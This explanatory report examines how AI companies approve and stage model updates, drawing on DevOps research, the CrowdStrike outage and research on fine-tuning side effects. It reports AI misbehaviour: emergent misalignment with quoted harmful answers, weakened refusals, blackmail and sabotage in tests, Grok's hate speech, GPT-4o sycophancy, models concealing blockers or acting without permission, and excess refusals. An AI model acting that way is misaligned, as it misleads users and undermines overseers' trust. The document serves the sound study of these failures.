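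DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* is less favourable to tiers. The survey, which had almost 1,000 respondents, examined formal processes that require a board or senior manager to approve "significant changes". Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Low performers released software between once a month and once every six months, took between a week and a month to restore service, and had to repair 46–60% of their changes. The best teams released several times a day, restored service within an hour and had to repair no more than 15%.

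Only 12% of respondents were low performers, so the 2.6 figure can sound more alarming than it is. If half of all teams had a formal process and the figure compares simple proportions, about 17% of those teams would be low performers, compared with 7% of the others. Most teams with a formal process would therefore not be low performers.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval reduced the failure rate. It also found that people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. Some of the damage attributed to formal approval may therefore come from confusing procedures, which an organisation can fix without abolishing sign-off.

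The findings on speed agree from year to year, but those on failures are less consistent. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, on the first of these surveys, found that outside approval had no effect on the time to restore service and barely reduced failed changes. The book reports slower restoration with outside approval. The 2019 report describes the earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which, taken literally, would mean that heavy approval went with fewer failures.

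DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results. Other companies' research points in a similar direction. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associated effective change management with more automation and less manual approval. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general was associated with much better availability.

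### What self-reported correlations can show

DORA asked each person about approval and performance at the same time, so it can't tell which came first. An organisation may create an approval board because it has frequent failures, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. This could produce the same correlation even if the boards did some good.

The respondents also rated their own teams, and someone annoyed by a slow board may rate more harshly. DORA acknowledges that its survey probably reached mostly organisations that already knew about DevOps. It did check whether industry and company size affected performance, and found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse.

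The surveys measured failure coarsely. In 2019 respondents chose from bands, the lowest of which was 0–15%, so a team whose board halved its failure rate from 10% to 5% would give the same answer. The measure also ignored severity, so a change that briefly slowed a website counted the same as one that crashed millions of computers. A company might reasonably keep a board to prevent one disaster in ten years, and these surveys could not show whether such a board worked.

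The programmer Martin Fowler, who largely agrees with *Accelerate* and wrote a foreword to it, wanted other researchers to confirm its results by different methods. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since used firms' own records to analyse more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019 (*Implementing Technology Change*, 2021). Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

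These figures cast doubt on the boards but don't prove that they were useless. Major changes are more complex to begin with, and a team may prepare more carefully because it expects a review. The FCA also found that firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, as the engineers would expect, but so did firms with longer-established governance arrangements. Firms that used DevOps for more of their development had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive.

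There is therefore fairly good evidence that outside approval slows teams down, but much weaker evidence that it fails to prevent failures, especially rare and serious ones.

### A staged release in numbers

Engineers often call the first stage of a staged release a "canary", after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited release followed by an evaluation.

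Suppose the imaginary company has 10 million conversations a day and wants to release a retrained model. It randomly assigns 1% of users to the new model and keeps them on it so that their experience is consistent. It then compares their conversations with those of an equally large group on the old model. If the results are good after a day, the company widens the release to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. If they are bad, it returns the first group to the old model.

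| Share of users | Conversations a day | Daily failures if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Daily failures if the rate is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 million | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 million | 500 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 |

A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times on the first day. If the company noticed and stopped there, ten conversations would have gone wrong instead of a thousand. The rarer fault has about a 90% chance of not appearing that day, so the company would probably see it only after widening the release.

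Even ten failures are easy to miss. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Complaints may not help much either. If 1 in 200 conversations leads to a complaint whichever model the user has, each group would produce about 500 complaints. The two totals would typically differ by about 30 by chance, so ten extra complaints would not stand out. The company needs an automatic check for the particular fault, such as a program that searches replies for other customers' account numbers.

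A longer first stage gives better data but delays the release, while a larger one represents users better but exposes more of them to a bad update. The Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič described these trade-offs in a talk, according to New Relic, which sells monitoring software. He added that tracking more measures can catch more problems but also produces more false signals.

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large benefit for an automatic procedure, but other measures would be needed to prevent the rest.

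### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). The company had a staged release process but did not use it for this kind of update.

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways in which the company changed the sensor.

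New versions of the sensor itself went through automated and manual tests. CrowdStrike then installed them on its own computers, gave them to early adopters and finally offered them to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike's "Rapid Response Content" consisted of small files that its sensor used to detect new attacks. These files were configuration data, not code, and CrowdStrike wanted to send them quickly as threats changed. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it out without a staged release.

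CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new sensor version added a way to detect one type of attack. The definition of that method listed 21 inputs for each file to use, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look for the missing input.

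CrowdStrike ran a stress test on 5 March and released the first file of this type the same day. It released three more in April, and all four worked because they too used the wildcard.

One of two new files on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st place. The Content Validator passed it because the validator was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 items. When the sensor tried to read the missing item, it read beyond the end of its list and Windows crashed.

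CrowdStrike released the files at 04:09 UTC and withdrew the faulty content 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Withdrawing it protected computers that came online afterwards, but didn't restart those that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, a difference within the usual weekly variation.

CrowdStrike then made several changes:

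- It corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.
- It added tests that use a specific value in every field, and began testing every new file instead of relying on the first of each type.
- It introduced staged release for these files, starting with a canary and pausing between groups to collect data.
- It gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files.
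- It hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code.

The outage is strong evidence for staged release. Each affected sensor failed the next time Windows sent it a particular kind of routine notification, so a release to 1% of machines would probably have revealed the fault quickly and spared the other 99%. Senior sign-off would have been less likely to help, because an executive would have seen that the file had passed its check and that four similar files had worked.

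The CrowdStrike outage is also evidence against sorting updates by kind. The company had a fast track for changes that looked minor, and the category "configuration, not code" was a poor guide to what a file could do. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it staged new model weights but sent prompt edits to everyone at once because they were only text. The engineers propose staging every update, including small ones.

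A crash, however, is unusually easy to notice. A model that gives slightly worse advice keeps running and may please its users. Before fully releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran A/B tests comparing it with the previous version on a small share of users, and the results looked good.

### When going back is too late

Canary releases are suited to catching faults that appear quickly. According to *Canary Release*, an article on Fowler's website, engineers want a canary to finish within minutes or hours, while an A/B test can take days to collect enough data. If a model encourages lonely users to withdraw from their friends, the effect may take a month to become visible, long after a four-day release would have reached everyone.

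Engineers can reply that the company could run the first stage for a month or keep a small group on the old version for comparison. Either would help with a yearly retraining. But the imaginary company makes thirty updates a week, so giving each a month-long trial would mean running nearly 130 trials at once. The company therefore has to judge which updates could cause slow harm before it has any results.

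Rollback can't undo some harms, such as those caused by an email the model has already sent. Engineers would deal with this by restricting what the model can do at first, for instance by letting it draft emails but not send them. That is a good precaution, but the model still has to send its first real email at some point.

Rollback and staged release fail most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and can't limit the release to 1% of the public, because any of those people can pass the file on. The developer could first offer the model in stages through its own service and publish the weights later. This would find ordinary faults, but it wouldn't show what people could do with the model after retraining it. Someone has to decide before publication whether to accept that risk.

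Users can become attached to a version, too. Suppose the customer-service model has been warmer for two months when engineers discover that it is also less honest. If the company rolls it back, some customers will miss the warmer replies, and businesses that adjusted their prompts to the new model will have to adjust and test them again. The company could keep both versions available for a while, but anyone who stayed with the warmer one would keep getting less honest answers.

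### Who answers for an update

Sign-off gives customers and regulators a named person to hold responsible. Many rules also require "segregation of duties", meaning that nobody can be the sole approver of a change they wrote.

DORA argues that a colleague's review satisfies this requirement without a board. The company's software records who wrote each change and who approved it. Automatic limits can then restrict what the author and reviewer can do together, for example by blocking a change that would raise computing costs too far even if the reviewer has approved it. *Management Practices for Software* adds that auditors get a complete record, including which tests ran.

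Such a record shows who approved an update, but that person may be a junior engineer with no authority to accept a risk on behalf of a million customers. A company could make an executive responsible for the release rules instead of each release. The executive would set the size and length of each stage and the results that stop the release. The executive would answer for the rules if a bad update passed under them, and engineers would answer for skipping a stage.

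DORA recommends flagging high-risk changes for extra scrutiny and warns against treating all changes equally. It would also keep boards for business decisions that need senior sign-off, such as whether releasing sooner is worth the added risk. Its position is closer to tiered approval than its criticism of boards suggests, although it would send far fewer changes to senior approvers.

### The five sample updates without sign-off

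DORA's research concerns ordinary software, and its advice needs some adapting for AI models. An engineer can often predict what a colleague's code will do by reading it, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. Reviewers have to look at the training data and test results instead, so catching problems depends more on tests and staged release.

Applied strictly, this view would handle the five updates as follows, with no executive approving any of them individually.

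| Sample update | Check before release | Staged release | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone edit | A colleague reads the wording, and automatic tests run | 1% of the product's users, then 10%, then all | Restore the old wording within minutes |
| Stricter filter | The safety team runs it on past messages and reads a sample of those it would block | 1% of users, with a count of genuine messages blocked | Switch back to the old filter |
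| Insurer's fine-tune | A colleague reviews the letters and the test results | The insurer's staff check replies before sending them, then stop checking a growing share | Return to the original model |
| Retrained default model | Engineers from all three products review the test results | Two weeks of gradual widening, with the old model still running | Return users to the old model |
| Permission to send email | Automatic tests use dummy accounts | Drafts only, then emails that the user confirms, then unconfirmed emails for 1% of users | Withdraw the permission, though sent emails remain sent |

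Staged release works best for the retrained model, because even 1% of its users produce enough conversations to reveal many faults. It works worst for the insurer. If the insurer has 2,000 conversations a day, a 1% release covers 20, and a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about once in 500 days. Even in a full release, it would appear only about once in five days. Staged release therefore helps the company most with updates that a programme would send to executives, and least with those it would leave to a project sponsor.

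The best teams in DORA's research restored service in less than an hour. That is realistic for reversing a change to a prompt or a filter, but OpenAI took a day to roll back GPT-4o. A company that relies on rollback for a retrained model should keep the old model running throughout the release and practise switching back to it.

Permission to send email is the hardest change to leave to engineers. The stages limit how many people a mistake could hurt, and the drafts would reveal many faults before the model sent anything. But the final step lets the model send email without the user's confirmation, and tests can't determine whether that convenience is worth occasionally sending a confidential email to the wrong person. Under DORA's guidance, the company could treat this as a business decision and have an executive decide whether to approve that step.

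## Whether a small edit to a model stays small

Sorting updates by kind and reach works only if narrow edits have narrow effects. Training a model on an insurer's letters affects only that insurer's customers, but it might change how the model answers questions unrelated to insurance.

Researchers have found both wide and narrow effects, sometimes from nearly identical edits.

### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

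Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of dangerous test requests to which the model gave a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is outdated, but the effect has also appeared in later models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals in the open models Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 at first complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After training on only 100 harmless examples, one complied with 85.7% and the other with 59.6%. Two other skills declined much less, so a team that checked only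 whether the model was still useful could easily have missed the damage.

The loss isn't always so large. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6.5%.

One explanation is that safety training is brittle, so almost any further training can disturb it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes methods that build on this idea. Some identify the harmless training examples that weaken safety the most, and others limit how much training can change the weights that refusals depend on.

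These results suggest that reading the letters can't show whether the insurer's fine-tune has weakened the model's safeguards. Someone has to test the model's refusals after each fine-tune, even if every letter is harmless.

### Training on insecure code

Some fine-tunes change much more than refusals. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained to behave badly in one narrow subject begins to behave badly in unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*.

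The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned security. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as they had expected.

They then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored each answer for harm, and they discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

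Three comparison groups helped to show what had caused this:

| Training examples | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with no explanation | 20% of answers |
| Secure code for similar requests | Nothing similar |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | Nothing similar |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Nothing similar, although the model complied with more harmful requests |

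The second and fourth groups rule out programming and weaker refusals as the whole cause. The third is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues think the model learned from the apparent intent of the assistant in the examples. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a flaw into a stranger's program, but not if it supplies a flawed program for a lesson.

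This partly supports sorting by kind. A reviewer who read the full examples and asked whether the assistant was harming the user could have flagged the right group, but the description "a fine-tune on code for one product" would not have been enough.

The insurer's letters could raise the same concern if many of them wrongly told policyholders that their claims were invalid. They would resemble the insecure code, since the writer harms the reader and gives no sign of it. This is an inference from the experiments, and it may overstate the risk, because most of the data in this research came at least partly from AI models. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared but was closely tied to incoherent answers.

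The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that tested only refusals would probably have approved it. An honesty test would have been better at detecting the change. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, deception changed the most, rising by 23 percentage points.

The 20% figure also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein.

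### How often other models show it

Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. Other researchers produced rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect was by training 12 open models on insecure code. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another AI scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best. The researchers trained each model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.

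Five of the 12 showed a statistically significant effect at least once:

| Model | Weights | Lower score than the secure-code version, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.0 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.0 |

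Only the first two showed it in both runs. The other three make it hard to sort updates in advance, because the same examples and model gave different results by chance. An approver who had read all the training data could not have known which result to expect.

The subject of a narrow fine-tune matters too. Chua and colleagues, whose work Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found no misalignment when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% when they trained it on harmful medical answers.

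Two other papers give reason for more scepticism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle and highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. These findings make emergent misalignment less alarming as a general danger, but they don't help an approver, because if minor properties of the data decide the outcome, two fine-tunes with similar descriptions on an approval form can behave very differently.

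These experiments don't cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but there are reasons to expect that some of those models would react in the same way. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the effect was stronger in larger models, and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. Newer safety training may have made models more robust, but outsiders will find this harder to check as OpenAI closes its self-service fine-tuning.

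### Explanations and countermeasures

Surprisingly, training a model on insecure code can affect its opinions about humanity. A leading explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share the same internal mechanisms. As a model answers, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code strengthened a pattern they called a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns in models they had fine-tuned separately, and could use them to suppress bad behaviour across models.

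If this is right, a company might predict some side effects before training. Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded its activations as it read the test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they report that these recordings could predict the model's alignment scores on the same questions after fine-tuning. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect, so replacing tests of the finished model with this method would be premature.

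The simplest countermeasure is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every five steps and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than the secure-code version. In the seven runs that showed the effect, this copy had learned 93% of the task on average. They could not choose among saved copies of GPT-4o, so they made each training step much smaller. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance.

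Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping. When they trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, its performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment began, so stopping early enough to avoid misalignment would have meant worse coding performance. The two teams used different models and measures, so both findings may hold. Even in Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the last safe copy of Qwen3-235B came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A company therefore couldn't set a safe stopping point once and approve every later fine-tune that kept to it.

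Other methods change the training data. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused the effect only when it made up at least 75% of the examples, and that a little extra training on good examples notably reduced it. *An Emergent Mirage* casts some doubt on such quick repairs. Its models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of that recovery depended on the length of the answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

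### Alignment training that doesn't spread

Developers often have the opposite problem. They want training in good behaviour to carry over to everything a model does, but it doesn't. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

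The clearest example comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on stories in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these stories lowered it to about 1%.

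The improvement was mostly confined to situations like those in the training. Training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

A smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, then had a wider effect. It took only 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many as the larger set of stories, to produce the same improvement in the original test. The model also did better in the wider audits.

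The amount and subject of the training were therefore poor guides to how far its effects would spread. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, although the two updates would have looked almost the same on an approval form.

The same training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, and the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A company that has safely fine-tuned one version of a model can't assume that the same examples will be safe for the next version.

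### Grok's tone instructions

A system prompt edit leaves the weights alone, but it may not be more predictable than a fine-tune. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The independent AI researcher Simon Willison collected xAI's explanation and the changes to its published prompts.

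xAI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 8 July. It removed and varied lines of the prompt to find out which were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to echo whatever users had already written in the conversation, including hate speech.

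Two of the three lines are about style and are much like the tone edit among the five sample updates. They affected one product, granted no new permissions and were easy to delete. Under the kind-and-reach scheme, a reviewer might have sent the executives the line about causing offence because it could weaken a safeguard, but the instruction to match a user's tone would probably have stayed with the product team.

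Reading the prompt was not a reliable way to find the fault, even afterwards. Willison first suspected two instructions in xAI's published prompt, one to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and the other not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI then blamed different lines, and at least the one about causing offence had never appeared in its published prompts.

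The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behaviour, because a small change of wording can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison replied that even if the prompt did unlock it, that would suggest xAI took a looser approach to safety. If they are right, the danger of a prompt edit depends partly on the model.

### How much wording matters elsewhere

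Betley and colleagues' experiments support that view. When they asked their fine-tuned models the same questions but requested answers in programming formats, the GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers significantly more often. With one of the formats, models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers. In a related experiment with lists of numbers, changing the format made another fine-tuned GPT-4o give more misaligned answers, but the original GPT-4o gave none in any format.

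Changing a single word can also matter. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name in the prompt. The model misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. The researchers suspect that another name detaches the model from the character its safety training shaped. Businesses often rename assistants, and few would think the change needs a safety review. The result is a reason to check an assistant after renaming it, but the test was artificial and the model is old, so it doesn't show that renamed assistants are dangerous.

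Many system prompts make little difference. Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each set of training data. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 5.5% of requests with one prompt and 4.5% with the other. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 19 to 26 percentage points.

Changing a model's instructions can also correct a fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI added a few lines of instructions in Codex, which substantially reduced the omissions, roughly as intended.

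### Side effects of safety patches

A safety patch can have side effects, though its purpose can make it look safer than other edits. The most familiar is excess refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. In the invented test results for the second sample update, the stricter filter wrongly refused another 0.3% of ordinary requests. At 10 million conversations a day with one request each, that would be 30,000 more wrongful refusals a day. The patch could still be worthwhile, but only if the fraud it prevents is serious enough.

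A patch can fix a fault without making the model much less capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved general ability. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they were selected by a search that rewarded both safety and ability, so a patch that an engineer writes quickly may do worse.

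Some patches have made a fault worse or harder to find. Inoculation prompting rewords training examples so that the instructions ask for the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues used it to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but certain prompts could still bring the behaviour back. In other settings, Wichers and colleagues found that the method made two of six models more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to. Dubiński and colleagues studied three countermeasures that companies use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them ordinary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lists both of these results among the limits of current remedies.

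xAI's next repair to Grok shows a side effect that a reader could foresee. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. It later added the words "even when asked". The instruction would stop the joke, but as written it would also keep Grok from finding accurate reports about itself.

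To measure a patch's side effects, a company needs to know how the model behaved beforehand. That can be difficult when it gets the model from someone else. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a patch for fine-tuned open models, notes that organisations have to decide whether to use, block or patch such models without full records of how the supplier trained them. Before applying the patch, it therefore measures how much safety each fine-tune has lost.

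### Which features predict wide effects

The content of the training examples is the most useful warning sign, and an approver can check it in advance. The size of an edit and the part of the system it changes are much weaker guides.

| Feature | Evidence | How well it predicts wide effects |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in which the assistant secretly harms the user | Insecure code caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o, but the same code written at the user's request did not | Well in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models reacted in both runs |
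| Examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour | Advice on ethical dilemmas improved behaviour in very different situations | Promising, from experiments at one company |
| Size of the model | Correlation of 0.67 with emergent misalignment across 13 models | Moderately |
| Length of training | Misalignment often appeared after the model had learned most of the task | Moderately, but the safe stopping point varied between runs |
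| Number of examples | 100 harmless examples badly weakened refusals, while thousands of stories about good behaviour had narrow effects | Poorly |
| Part of the system changed | Lines about tone in a system prompt contributed to Grok's hate speech | Poorly |

A correlation of 0.67 means size accounts for about 45% of the variation between models (0.67² ≈ 0.45), and this is based on only 13 models. A company can use size as a reason to be more careful with its largest model, but not to decide which of thirty weekly updates to worry about, because size doesn't describe the edit.

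The company could sort updates better by asking what the examples or instructions suggest about the assistant's character. That question would probably have caught the insecure code and might have caught Grok's line about causing offence. It would have missed the harmless examples that weakened refusals, and it could not have shown which of two identical training runs would go wrong.

A short test on unrelated subjects would catch many of the remaining cases. If a fine-tune makes 6% of a model's answers misaligned, 50 independent answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. If the rate is 0.5%, the company needs about 600 answers for the same chance. The test would miss behaviour that appears only in contexts it doesn't cover, but a team could run it on every fine-tune before deciding who should approve the update.

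## Combined changes, urgent fixes and skipped reviews

Testing a fine-tune before release shows how it affects the current model, but not how it will interact with nine other changes released in the same week. Tiered approval assumes that changes which are safe separately are also safe together, that there is time to ask the right person, and that staff will ask. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tested these assumptions.

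### How OpenAI built the April 2025 update

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small adjustments to its training separately, combined the useful ones into a single model and evaluated the result. The adjustments in the April 2025 update included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

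One adjustment added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

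Adjustments that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three new rewards each favour the flattering reply by 0.4 points. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 points with one new reward and by 0.2 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery. Testing each new reward alone, and then every pair, would not have revealed the problem.

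### The checks and the warning

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; tests for deception rarely blocked a launch | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
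| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate models down to a handful and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praise the user.

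The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI then released the update on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". It began the release on 24 April and the rollback on 28 April.

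### Whether sign-off improved the decision

The people who launched the update knew about the objection and had the authority to stop it. A more senior person might have made the same decision, because they would have seen the same good scores and the same hard-to-measure doubts.

The approvers also had a reason to trust the scores. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of the product's success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who made the final decision. A project sponsor in a programme can face the same conflict, because the sponsor both answers for the project's success and decides whether a change to it goes ahead.

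OpenAI promised several reforms:

- It would approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one.
- It would block a launch on the strength of testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its trials with users.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
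- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is some evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Under the process OpenAI described in 2025, tests for deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches.

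The GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't test the harder promise, to act on impressions when the measurements look good. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on OpenAI's alignment tests, so the measurements supported caution. Commercial pressure also continued after the sycophantic update. In October 2025 Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

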